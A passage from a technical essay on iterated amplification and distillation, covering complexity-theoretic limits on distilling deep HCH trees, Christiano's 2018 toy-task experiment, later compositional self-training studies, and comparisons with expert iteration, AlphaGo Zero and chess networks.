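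The table shows how these limits apply to trees with a fixed branching factor of at least two, polynomial work at each node and a polynomial limit on every context.

| Depth of the tree | Number of nodes | What such trees can solve | Can one polynomial-time call match them on every question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, such as 10 | Fixed | Problems in P | Yes, in principle |
| Proportional to log n | Polynomial | Problems in P | Yes, in principle |
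| Polynomial in n | Exponential | Problems in PSPACE | No, if P and PSPACE differ (widely believed) |
| Exponential in n | Doubly exponential | Problems in EXPTIME | No (proved) |

### Why one call can't match every deep tree

An ordinary computer can simulate in polynomial time an agent with fixed weights and a polynomial limit on its chain of thought, so any problem that the agent solves completely is in P. HCH with unlimited depth can solve problems in EXPTIME that are not in P, such as Go on boards of any size. The agent must therefore answer some question differently from the tree, which proves the bottom row.

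In fact it must do so on infinitely many questions. If there were only finitely many exceptions, a programmer could list them with their correct answers, and the agent together with the list would solve the problem in polynomial time. The proof doesn't give an error rate, however. The agent may still be wrong on only a tiny share of all questions, and the induction in the previous section could fail on those alone.

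This rules out the strongest version of the claim, in which an agent of fixed size and compute converges to HCH and agrees with it on every question. The claim can hold only for some questions, which is one more reason to define effective depth on a stated set of questions.

The proof matters less for trees that someone might actually try to distill. Iterated amplification adds about one level per round, so it would take 2¹⁰⁰ rounds to reach a depth of 2¹⁰⁰. A thousand rounds are conceivable, and for trees of about that depth the limit depends on the unproved belief that P and PSPACE differ. Christiano's ten-level tree belongs in the top row of the table, where the theory does not rule out distillation. But "in principle" in the table allows the call to take as long as the whole tree. The theory treats a factor of twelve million as a constant, but it would matter to anyone paying for the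 calls.

These arguments also apply only loosely to people, who can sort a hundred names but not a trillion, even though sorting takes only polynomial time. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes having AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. It uses the same kind of proof to show that a polynomial-time judge could settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides argued perfectly. It describes such arguments as "analogies only", with no expectation that practical machine learning will reach all of PSPACE.

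### What the weights can store

The proof covers the computation done when the agent answers but not the computation done in training. A defender of the claim could reply that the weights store the results of a very large computation, much as a printed table of logarithms once saved its users years of arithmetic.

Theorists study this possibility as non-uniform computation. A program receives extra text, called advice, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of advice, however hard that advice is to produce. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates using T steps of chain of thought, if its internal vectors can grow with the logarithm of the question's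 length. Since the circuit may differ for each length, a series of such networks, one per length, can solve every problem in P/poly.

Nobody has proved that any problem in EXPTIME lies outside P/poly, so the proof that P and EXPTIME differ doesn't rule out a series of growing networks that together match even exponentially deep trees. Most theorists would be astonished if such a series existed. EXPTIME contains NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, and a classical theorem shows that if all of NP were in P/poly, a hierarchy of classes that theorists believe to be distinct would collapse to its second level. This is strong circumstantial evidence against such a series of networks.

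The reply also works only if the networks can grow. A network of fixed size stores a fixed amount of information, and a programmer could copy all of it into an ordinary program, so the original proof applies again. A trillion weights of 16 bits each could hold a complete table of answers to every yes-or-no question 43 bits long, which is about five characters of text. Each further character would make the table 256 times larger. To answer questions of ordinary length, a network must therefore learn some method of finding the answer rather than store a table.

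Even if the network may grow, training it takes computation. Suppose the coordinator is a program, and the number of rounds, the number of training questions and the computation per call all grow polynomially with n. Training software usually takes its random numbers from a deterministic generator, so training followed by answering is one polynomial-time program. That program must also give different answers from exponentially deep trees on infinitely many questions. The weights can hold what the defender needs only if the computation used in training grows faster than any polynomial. Iterated amplification is attractive because its training is supposed to take far less computation than that.

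### Typical questions and shortcuts

Complexity classes describe the worst case. A problem is outside P if every fast program fails on some questions, even ones that no one would ever ask. Many Go positions are easy to judge because one player is far ahead, however large the full tree of moves is. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field. If typical questions are easy, the agent could match the tree on nearly every question, and the theorems would matter little in practice.

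For some problems, though, typical questions seem hard too. Widely used encryption relies on the belief that nobody can quickly find the factors of a number made by multiplying two large random primes. Anyone with such a number can write down the tree of halved ranges described above, but as far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer can compute the tree's answer in polynomial time.

In the same tree, high accuracy on typical subquestions may be of little use. If N is the product of two primes, only one of them lies below the square root, so only one range at each level contains a divisor. An agent that always says there is no divisor would be right about nearly every range, but a coordinator who relied on it would always get the main question wrong.

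The agent may also find a shortcut, since it need not follow the tree's steps. If N has no divisor between 2 and its square root, it is prime, and since 2002 mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primality that doesn't search for divisors. A single call to the agent could run this test in its chain of thought and so match a tree of 1,024 levels.

But iterated amplification might never find this shortcut. It has to work upwards through the subquestions, and the prime test doesn't answer those, because it can show that N has a divisor without showing which half of the range contains it. An agent that could reliably answer such questions for any range could find the divisor by repeated halving, and nobody knows a fast way of doing that. Training would therefore get stuck at ranges too wide to search, well before it reached the main question. A coordinator could avoid this by splitting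 the problem differently, for instance into the steps of the prime test, but would already have to know the test. So besides a network that can answer the main question, there must be one in each round that can answer the intermediate questions.

A shortcut may also work only on the questions used to test it. Yang and colleagues, who ran an experiment on a 4×4 Go board, warn that a model can sometimes reach the right result "through shortcuts" instead of the intended search. By the definition of effective depth, such a model still matches the tree on the positions tested, but it will give wrong answers in the next round if the coordinator asks about positions where the shortcut fails.

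## The 2018 experiment that ran the whole loop

We can't know from theory whether ordinary training will find a suitable network in every round. Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2018 by running amplification and distillation from start to finish on five small computing problems. As of July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as "in its very early stages", with experiments only on toy problems.

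### Four processes at once

A short program played H, the coordinator, and the agent X was a transformer that began by answering at random. The agent could read all the facts of a problem at once, such as every road on a map, while H could look up only one fact at a time, such as whether a road joins two towns. These lookups always returned the right answer without involving the agent, which handled every other subquestion.

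Four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answered a sample of questions with the agent's help, and the system recorded every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. A second transformer, the predictor, trained on these records to choose the subquestions and final answers that H would choose.
3. The predictor took H's place and answered many more questions with the agent's help. The system stored each question with its final answer.
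4. The agent trained on the stored pairs.

Amplification takes place in step 3 and distillation in step 4. Steps 1 and 2 save H's labour.

The method limits each of these processes to one level of subquestions, and the system discards the subquestions once it has a final answer. If the subanswers contradict one another or don't lead to an answer, H replies with a question mark.

Learning from a target that keeps changing can make training unstable. Christiano and colleagues therefore built the amplified system from an average of the agent's weights over about 1,000 training batches, instead of its latest weights. Early trials suggested this helped.

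### The five tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task. The table gives the tasks at full size, with the total number of queries the system made to H during training.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do k moves lead from a given item, when a fixed rule sends each of 64 items to another place? | Ask for half the moves twice, and add one move if k is odd | 7,000 |
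| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable, given 64 definitions that build on one another? | Ask for the values of the two variables in its definition, then look up their combination | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with some digits left open? | Fill the first open digit with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
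| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains a given point, among 64 points? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for the label of that point's group | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point to another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

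Permutation powering shows most clearly what the agent takes over from the tree. A permutation σ of 64 items can be drawn as 64 arrows, with one leaving each item and one arriving at it. σ³⁷(x) is the item reached by starting at x and following 37 arrows. To find it, H asks the agent where 18 arrows lead from x and then where 18 more lead from there, and looks up the last arrow without the agent.

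Running the whole tree would mean splitting the subquestions too. Each question about 18 arrows becomes two questions about nine, each question about nine becomes two about four and a lookup of a single arrow, and each question about four becomes two about two. H can follow two arrows without help by looking up one and then the next. The tree has five levels, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 questions, or 31 in total, not counting the 37 lookups of single arrows. Its executed depth is 4 because four levels lie below the original question.

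The trained agent answers the question about σ³⁷ in one call. Its training data included the arrows, questions of this kind and their final answers, but none of the 30 questions below the top one. It may well use a faster method than the tree's. It reads all 64 arrows together, so it could work out where two arrows lead from every item, combine those jumps into jumps of four, and keep doubling to reach jumps of 32 in five stages. Christiano and colleagues did not examine which method their agents learned.

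The shortest path task fits the picture of a tree less well. To find the first point on a route, H asks the agent that same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking the agent again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If both candidates are possible next steps, H asks for their distances to the destination and keeps the closer one. The question never gets smaller, so the full tree would never end. The agent improves because the comparison tends to give a slightly better answer than the agent alone, but the agent's final ability doesn't correspond to any particular tree depth.

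### Labels, computation and the curriculum

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on correct answers. Iterated amplification solved the tasks and was at worst modestly slower than this training. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas the predictor learned H's part from 6,000 to 24,000 queries.

These figures count different things. In each query, H gives only the next step in a problem, and learning to halve a number of moves is much easier than learning where 37 moves lead. Iterated amplification saved the work of labelling the agent's training questions, but the agent still had to learn from a very large number of question-answer pairs. Each run had between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 different problems, and by the end of training each problem came with 64 or 128 questions. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic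 tasks to need many more queries to H, since predicting a human coordinator might require a high-quality language model.

The amplified system called both the agent and the predictor three to ten times to produce one answer. The agent then trained on that answer about ten times before the system discarded it, so the computation per question roughly doubled. Training took no more wall-clock time because a separate machine produced the answers in parallel.

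Both kinds of training also relied on a curriculum, a schedule that moves from small problems to large ones. Training began with problems of size 8, and the size rose by one whenever the agent reached 85% accuracy, up to 64. Accuracy was measured against the amplified system's answers, leaving out the question marks, so the schedule for iterated amplification needed no answer key.

In permutation powering, the size is the number of items and is unrelated to the depth of the tree. The questions covered every depth from the beginning, with a fifth at each. An agent could therefore have reached 85% accuracy by correctly answering every question up to σ³¹ but only a quarter of those above it.

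### Accuracy at each depth

A plot in the paper's appendix shows the accuracy of the agent and of the amplified system at each depth of permutation powering during training. The depths are σ² and σ³, then powers 4 to 7, and so on up to powers 32 to 63. The amplified system soon gets all the questions about σ² and σ³ right, because the predictor can answer them from lookups alone. The agent learns these answers, which lets the amplified system answer questions about powers 4 to 7, and the agent then learns those.

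At each depth, the agent is always less accurate than the amplified system, since it is learning to imitate that system. The amplified system is also slightly less accurate at each depth than the agent is one level down. For example, to answer a question about σ³⁷, the amplified system needs two correct answers about σ¹⁸ from the agent. If the agent gets 99% of those right and its errors are independent, both answers will be right about 98% of the time.

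In this task, one wrong subanswer nearly always makes the final answer wrong. Two different items never lead to the same item, so if the agent gives the wrong item after 18 arrows, a correct answer to the next subquestion still leads to the wrong item. The final answer would be right only if a second error happened to cancel the first. By the error bound derived earlier, an agent that fails to learn 0.1% of the amplified answers at every depth could therefore be wrong on 3.1% of questions at depth 4.

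The curves also have a sawtooth shape. Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy at the largest size the agent had met so far, so it fell each time the curriculum added another item.

This plot is the closest thing in the paper to a measurement of effective depth. H's method is correct, so the full tree always gives the right answer to a question such as σ³⁷(x), and a computer can find that answer without the tree by following the arrows. The agent's accuracy on powers from 32 to 63 is therefore the share of those questions on which one call gives the same answer as a tree of depth 4. Christiano and colleagues report the results as curves, without a table of final accuracies.

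### How well it supports the claim

The experiment's best evidence is for transfer. The agents answered questions about permutations and networks that they had not seen in training nearly as well as agents trained on correct answers, without any outside check on the amplified system's answers.

The amount of computation per call also stayed fixed. The agent processed the facts of a problem in six layers and each question in three more, whether the question was about σ² or σ⁶³. It answered a permutation question with two symbols, so it could not write out a chain of thought. Any work it took over from the tree had to be done in those nine layers and the small network that wrote the symbols.

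Repetition worked for as many levels as the tasks contained, which was four levels of subquestions in permutation powering and five in wildcard search, where a pattern with six open digits leads to a tree of 63 questions. But every level of these trees has the same kind of question, split in the same way. In the paper's example of a realistic task, comparing two transit plans, the questions go from the total cost down to interest rates on debt and the travel habits of current passengers. An agent that has learned to halve a number of moves has not practiced handling new kinds of question at deeper levels.

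The experiment provides the least evidence about gain, because the design almost guaranteed it. H was a hand-coded program with a correct method and reliable lookups, so good subanswers always produced good answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn messy, realistic ways of doing so.

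The trees were also small enough to run. A program can work through 31 questions in an instant, and it can find σ³⁷(x) even faster by following 37 arrows. These tasks therefore did not need distillation to make the answers practical to compute. Christiano and colleagues chose such tasks because known answers let the experiments run with little compute and made them easy to evaluate.

### What became of Ought's proposals

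In 2019, Evans and colleagues proposed three projects for other researchers to take up, aiming to move beyond these limits. Each would train a single model on a wide range of ways to split problems, instead of a new model for each task.

The first project was on high-school mathematics problems written in ordinary language. One example is finding the derivative of f at x = 1, where f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ and g(y) = y − 2. This can be split into three subquestions, which are to write f as a polynomial (3x³ + x² − 2x), differentiate it (9x² + 2x − 2), and evaluate the derivative at 1 (9). Unlike the halves of a permutation question, these subquestions require different skills. Evans and colleagues suggested starting with an algorithm that splits the problems and bringing in human experts later. They doubted that the way people usually solve a problem would be the most useful way to split it for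 a model.

Another project would have trained models to imitate the internal steps of computer programs, such as those that sort a list or search a database. The remaining project was the scheme described earlier, which uses the slow amplified system only when the fast agent is unsure.

None of the three projects appears to have led to a published experiment. Evans and colleagues were not working on them when they wrote the document. Two readers of *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, the post that introduced it, asked to hear from anyone who took on a project or decided against one, but nobody in the thread reported back. Lack of code was not the obstacle, since Christiano had published the 2018 program and *Usable implementation of IDA available* offered a modified version that needed almost no further setup.

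Ought's *Progress update October 2019* (2019) describes a switch from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of experts' work, in experiments with more than 60 participants. Ought was also exploring whether language models could split questions automatically, and had reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex web questions. This work addressed a step that the 2018 experiment had left to a hand-coded program, but it did not involve distilling a tree into one call.

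### A closer test in 2026

The closest work to an extension of the 2018 experiment is *Compositional Self-Improvement* by Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026). They assembled answers to harder questions from a model's own answers to easier ones, trained the model on the assembled answers, and repeated this for three to twelve rounds. Each model started with correct answers to the simplest questions. As in 2018, a supplied plan split the harder questions. The trained model then had to answer those questions in one pass.

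Three of the tasks were artificial, including finding routes through a chain of rooms and adding long numbers. Two others used Qwen3.5 language models. In one, the model wrote a series of text-processing commands in Bash, a language for controlling a computer. In the other, it answered questions that take two to four steps, such as "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?"

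Without further training, Shin and colleagues also gave the initial model the plan at test time, had it answer the parts separately, and combined the results. This lets us compare one call to the trained model with running the split at test time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Initial model, one call | Initial model, running the split | Trained model, one call |
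|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through 13 rooms | 0.0 | 76.5 | 47.0 |
| Sums of 23-digit numbers | 0.0 | 4.0 | 80.0 |
| Bash, six commands | 0.6 | 92.9 | 82.6 |
| Two-step questions (largest model) | 43.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| Four-step questions (largest model) | 38.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 |

Training improved the single call in every row, but the single call did not always match the split. On 13-room routes, the trained model solved fewer than half the problems, although about 95% of its training answers for such routes were correct, so most of the loss came from distillation. The model was trained on 13-room routes only in the last of its twelve rounds, and more training might have narrowed the gap.

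The trained model added numbers far better than the method that produced its training data. Shin and colleagues split long numbers into blocks, added the blocks separately and joined the results, which gives a wrong answer whenever a digit carries from one block to the next. They left those sums out of the training data, but the model still learned to carry between blocks, perhaps because it had seen carries inside them. When they kept the faulty sums in, its accuracy at 23 digits was only 11%. So an agent can do better than the tree it learns from if someone knows where the tree goes wrong and can remove those answers.

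The results depended on the quality of the first model. After twelve rounds, accuracy on routes of 2 to 13 rooms averaged 80.9% when the first model solved 99.4% of single rooms, but only 19.4% when it solved 79.9%. Errors compounded, as the bound allows, because one wrong part spoils the whole route.

Gaps in training coverage also caused failures. All the Bash models had learned 119 commands individually, but 30 of these never appeared in the training examples that combined commands. Average accuracy was 88% on series of commands that the model had practised combining, and 46% on series made entirely of the other 30.

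Models can also improve by training on their own unaided answers, but splitting the problems took them further in a test on addition. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that such training can take transformers gradually from easy problems to hard ones. Shin and colleagues tried this on addition, adding one digit per round and discarding suspiciously short answers. After 16 rounds the model had reached only nine digits. From the same starting models, eight rounds with split sums reached 23 digits, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

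Gains from unaided self-training may also be smaller than they look. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model on its own answers, using only those that an exact checker had approved. The model improved from round to round, but the original model overtook it when both could make many attempts at each problem. The training had mainly made it easier to get answers that the original model could already find. Experiments on iterated amplification could use the same test by giving the initial agent many attempts at the deepest questions.

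Shin and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, supplied the splits themselves. They leave open how to find and check splits in less controlled settings. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that splitting by humans is hard to extend to complex tasks, and proposes training a strong model to break a task into parts that a human-level AI could easily judge. H would then be a trained model, and its mistakes in splitting questions would add to the agent's mistakes in answering them.

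## Game programs that train a network on the results of search

Programs that play board games have run a loop like iterated amplification on a far larger scale than the 2018 experiment. A player choosing a move has to consider the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on, and these possibilities form a tree that soon becomes too large to search in full. The programs search a small part of the tree, train a network on the results, and use the improved network to guide the next search.

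### Expert iteration in Hex

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named this method expert iteration and tested it on Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "expert" is a slow search program, and the "apprentice" is a neural network that outputs a move for a given position in one call.

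The first expert used Monte Carlo tree search without a network. It simulated 10,000 games from the current position, favouring moves that had done well in earlier simulations but also exploring ones it had rarely tried. Once a simulation left the part of the tree already explored, it continued with random moves until one side won. The expert then played the move it had tried most often.

Each round of expert iteration has four steps:

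1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to give those proportions in one call.
4. The next expert uses the new apprentice's preferences to decide which moves deserve most attention.

The first apprentice learned from 100,000 searched positions, and three more batches of 100,000 followed. The added positions came from the apprentice's own games, so training covered the situations it would get into. Playing without any search, the finished network won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from, so one call to the network was about as strong as the whole search.

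However, a network can be as strong as the search without always choosing the same moves, because many positions have several good ones. After the first batch, the two chose the same move in only about half of the positions. Win rates measure how good the moves are, but effective depth, as defined earlier, requires the agent to match the tree's answers. The results from games are therefore only indirect evidence of effective depth.

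The network also improved the search. With the apprentice's guidance, the expert won 97% of its games against the plain search at the same number of simulations. Guidance doubled the search time, but doubling the plain search's simulations instead let it win only 56% of games against the original version. In longer training runs, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts, so a single call to the network outplayed searches from previous rounds. The final expert won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, with 10,000 simulations each, and 59% when MoHex had ten times as many.

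According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how far the improved expert is ahead of the apprentice and how close the next apprentice comes to that expert. The first is gain and the second is transfer, though their paper uses different terms.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind independently developed the same idea in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with only random weights and the rules of Go. Its single network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

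Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move that led there. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The first simulations mostly try A. If they find a reply that captures a large group of stones, A's average falls and later simulations turn to B. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations try B, the training target for B is 75%. After training on many such positions, the network should favour moves like B without searching.

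The program chose every move in its training games this way, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. After each game, the network trained on the search's proportions for each position and on the winner.

| Iterated amplification | Expert iteration in Hex | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, H | The search program | The search program |
| Agent, X | The apprentice network | The network that rates moves and positions |
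| Amplify(H, X) | A search of 10,000 simulations, guided by the apprentice | A search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network |
| Distillation | Training on how often the search tried each move | The same, plus training on who won |

Anthony and colleagues saw steady improvement and no sign of instability as they repeated the cycle of search and training. AlphaGo Zero also avoided the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. Silver and colleagues trained it on 4.9 million games over three days, then trained a larger network on 29 million games over 40 days.

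### How much of the search the network absorbs

After the 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about three games in four. If the standard formula holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

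The network alone was nevertheless strong by earlier standards. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 with search running on 176 graphics processors. The new network, using one call per move, would be expected to win about 37% of games against it. Training had therefore made a single call nearly as strong as an earlier search program, though still far weaker than search using the same network.

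The gap overstates what distillation lost. In the rating games the program searched for five seconds per move, about twelve times as long as in training, so the network was never trained on searches that strong. Comparing the network with the 0.4-second searches used in training would be a fairer test of transfer and would presumably give a smaller gap.

DeepMind could also keep the search in the finished program. In iterated amplification, a user could likewise run the coordinator on top of the trained agent for important questions, which would take only a few extra calls per answer.

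Chess allows a cleaner comparison because *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) rated several programs in one tournament. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same principles. Stockfish is a conventional search engine that uses a small, fast network to evaluate positions. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluations.

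| Program | Network picks a move in one call | Network scores every legal move | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | not rated | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish) |

The results in the middle column use about 30 network calls per position, one to score each legal move, which amounts to looking one move ahead. For AlphaZero and Leela, this closes between a fifth and a third of the gap between one call and a search of 400 simulations.

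The transformer was trained with a single round of distillation, so it tests only transfer. Its 15.3 billion training examples took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time. The transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, against 99.8% for Stockfish, and only about 1% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it had not simply memorized the answers. But its rating implies that it would score only about 9% against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is "still beyond reach" and that a larger network may not be enough. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 rating points, while the next doubling added 40.

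Some of the loss came from the training labels. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues converted every such report to a 100% chance of winning. The labels therefore didn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and in won positions the network sometimes switched between plans and failed to win. They fixed this by having Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win, so the network's rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess includes a little help from search. A distilled agent could lose information in the same way if a coordinator's final answers left out something that the next round needed.

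The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both using search. These ratings are on a different scale from the ones above.

### Looking ahead inside the network

Ratings mix positions that need long calculation with positions that need almost none. Checkmate puzzles separate them better because each has a known depth. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent Leela network without search on puzzles with forced checkmates in one to five moves.

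| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without search | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both players, and a complete search to that depth would always find it. The network's agreement with the full tree on these puzzles therefore falls as the tree gets deeper, but not sharply. If solving a puzzle means getting every move right, part of the decline comes from longer puzzles offering more chances to fail. Lichess puzzles also come from real games, where familiar mating patterns recur, so a network may recognise the answer without calculating.

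Some calculation does take place inside the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier, 15-layer Leela network, which keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. They replaced one square's numbers with those the network had computed for a slightly altered position, and measured how much this hurt its choice of move. The square where the player's second move in the line would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in the tenth layer lowered the odds of the right move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the unrelated squares, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

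They also found a component that often moves information from the square of that later move to the square of the immediate one. A simple model could predict the later move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

These results show that a single call can contain look-ahead, but not how often it does. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because those were the most likely to need look-ahead. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

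Other influences can outweigh the look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to forget, and argues that learned preferences override its look-ahead. In one example from Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 29% and another move 36%. When they removed a white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate, the checkmate's probability rose to 92%. A search one move deep would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

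A coordinator that relied on this network would get good answers to most deep questions but occasionally a wrong answer to an easy one. Tree search can correct this kind of error by trying the overlooked move and finding that it ends the game.

### Search is not delegation

Game search matches the induction exactly in one simplified case. Suppose in each round the program looks only one move ahead, uses the current network to evaluate the resulting positions, and trains a new network on the best value it finds. If training is exact, the network after ten rounds gives a position the same value as a ten-move search that uses the original network to evaluate the final positions.

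Real searches run many moves deep in every round, so depth can't be worked out from the number of rounds. More importantly, nobody has to invent the subquestions in a game program. The rules of Go determine the legal moves, every call gets a complete position, and a fixed formula combines the results. A coordinator comparing two transit plans, however, has to decide what to ask, word each question so that a copy can understand it without the rest of the discussion, and weigh different kinds of answers against one another. Game programs therefore give strong evidence for the training half of the loop but hardly any about whether people can split hard questions usefully.

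Self-play also solves the coverage problem, because the positions that come up in a search resemble those in the program's games.

### What the winner of a game adds

DeepMind (2017) published its account of AlphaGo Zero on 18 October. The next day, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano called the program a "nice proof-of-concept" for his approach. He wanted AI systems to be aligned, meaning that they pursue what people want them to pursue. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures this, and nobody knows how to write one for most tasks. Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero as needing only a procedure that improves a policy, with training then moving the policy towards the procedure's fixed point. If people could find a procedure that makes a system more capable without changing what it is trying to do, such as letting it think for longer, the same kind of training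 might produce a powerful system that was still aligned.

But AlphaGo Zero has a reward as well, because every game has a winner. Suppose the network wrongly rates a formation of stones as safe. The search will steer towards that formation, the program will lose those games, and training on the results will lower the network's rating of it. AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the network's evaluations and does not play games out, although Christiano described the amplification step as search plus playing a game out to see who wins. The actual result is used afterwards, as a training target. So AlphaGo Zero receives outside correction during distillation, whereas iterated amplification has only the coordinator's answer to learn from at that step.

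A commenter on Christiano's post noted the same difference, saying that in Go "someone actually wins the game", which keeps the network's predictions grounded in reality. Someone replied that AlphaGo Zero is indeed better grounded than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and that this partly motivated the 2018 experiment. Another reader asked whether iterated amplification isn't grounded too, since the chain of consultations ends with a person who has nobody left to ask. The response was that the training data is grounded in this way, but the agent in iterated amplification never gets a signal like the result of a game, which has a winner even when both players are random.

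Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made the objection more forcefully in a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his view, the formal score at the end of the search keeps AlphaGo aimed at winning, and nothing in Christiano's scheme takes its place. He imagines a network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to directly produce the state the first would reach after 100 steps, runs the second network further from that state, trains a third on the result, and so on. If the original network stops improving after a certain number of steps, this process can't improve it further, because the network has no outside signal of whether its moves have become better or worse.

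Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time. Yudkowsky had already granted in his critique that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would ease the difficulty somewhat. But the proposal, as he understood it, uses people who work for a single day, and he doubted that any number of them could reach an understanding that none of them has. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about whether thinking can be broken into parts, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

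Yudkowsky's example shows that compressing a process does not raise its limit, as the induction also implies. People still dispute how good HCH itself is. Game programs can't settle that dispute, because the corresponding limit in Go is perfect play, since a search of the whole tree ends in positions that the rules can score.

AlexMennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (2018) argues that iterated amplification can work with flawed distillation, as long as the next round of amplification corrects the flaws. Mennen calls a Go program aligned if it is trying to win, even when it plays badly. A program that gives high values to the wrong positions is then partly misaligned, and search makes it better at reaching those positions. AlphaGo Zero recovers because it also detects that they turn out worse than predicted. In Mennen's account, search improves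 both alignment and capability, retraining makes both somewhat worse, and the loop works because the improvement from search is larger than the loss from retraining.

This is the condition that k stays below 1, applied to aims as well as answers. Mennen assigned correction to the human overseer, who can correct only the faults they can notice. AlphaGo Zero received the result of a game a few minutes after it began, but the overseer of a system that compares transit plans might wait years to find out that it had recommended the wrong one.

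## Language models trained to answer without writing out the steps

In Go, the subquestions come from the rules of the game. A language model can split a question into subquestions in words, which is closer to what a human coordinator does. Researchers have trained language models to give, in a single call, the answers that a slower procedure worked out. Most of these experiments run one round, so they test whether what the slower procedure can do transfers to a single call, but a few repeat the cycle.

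### Distilling one level of subquestions

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-70B-chat, an openly available model from Meta, to run slow procedures on questions without known answers. They kept only the final answers and trained the same model on the question-answer pairs, which is the distillation step of iterated amplification.

Branch-solve-merge, one of Yu and colleagues' procedures, closely resembles amplification. It decides which of two replies to a user is better. The model lists criteria that suit the user's request, separate calls judge the replies on each criterion, and the procedure averages the scores. Its executed depth is 1. They ran it on 19,672 pairs of replies, presenting each pair in both orders, and kept only the pairs where the same reply won both times. They then compared the verdicts with those of human judges on 273 new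 examples from the same collection and on MT-bench, a separate set of questions.

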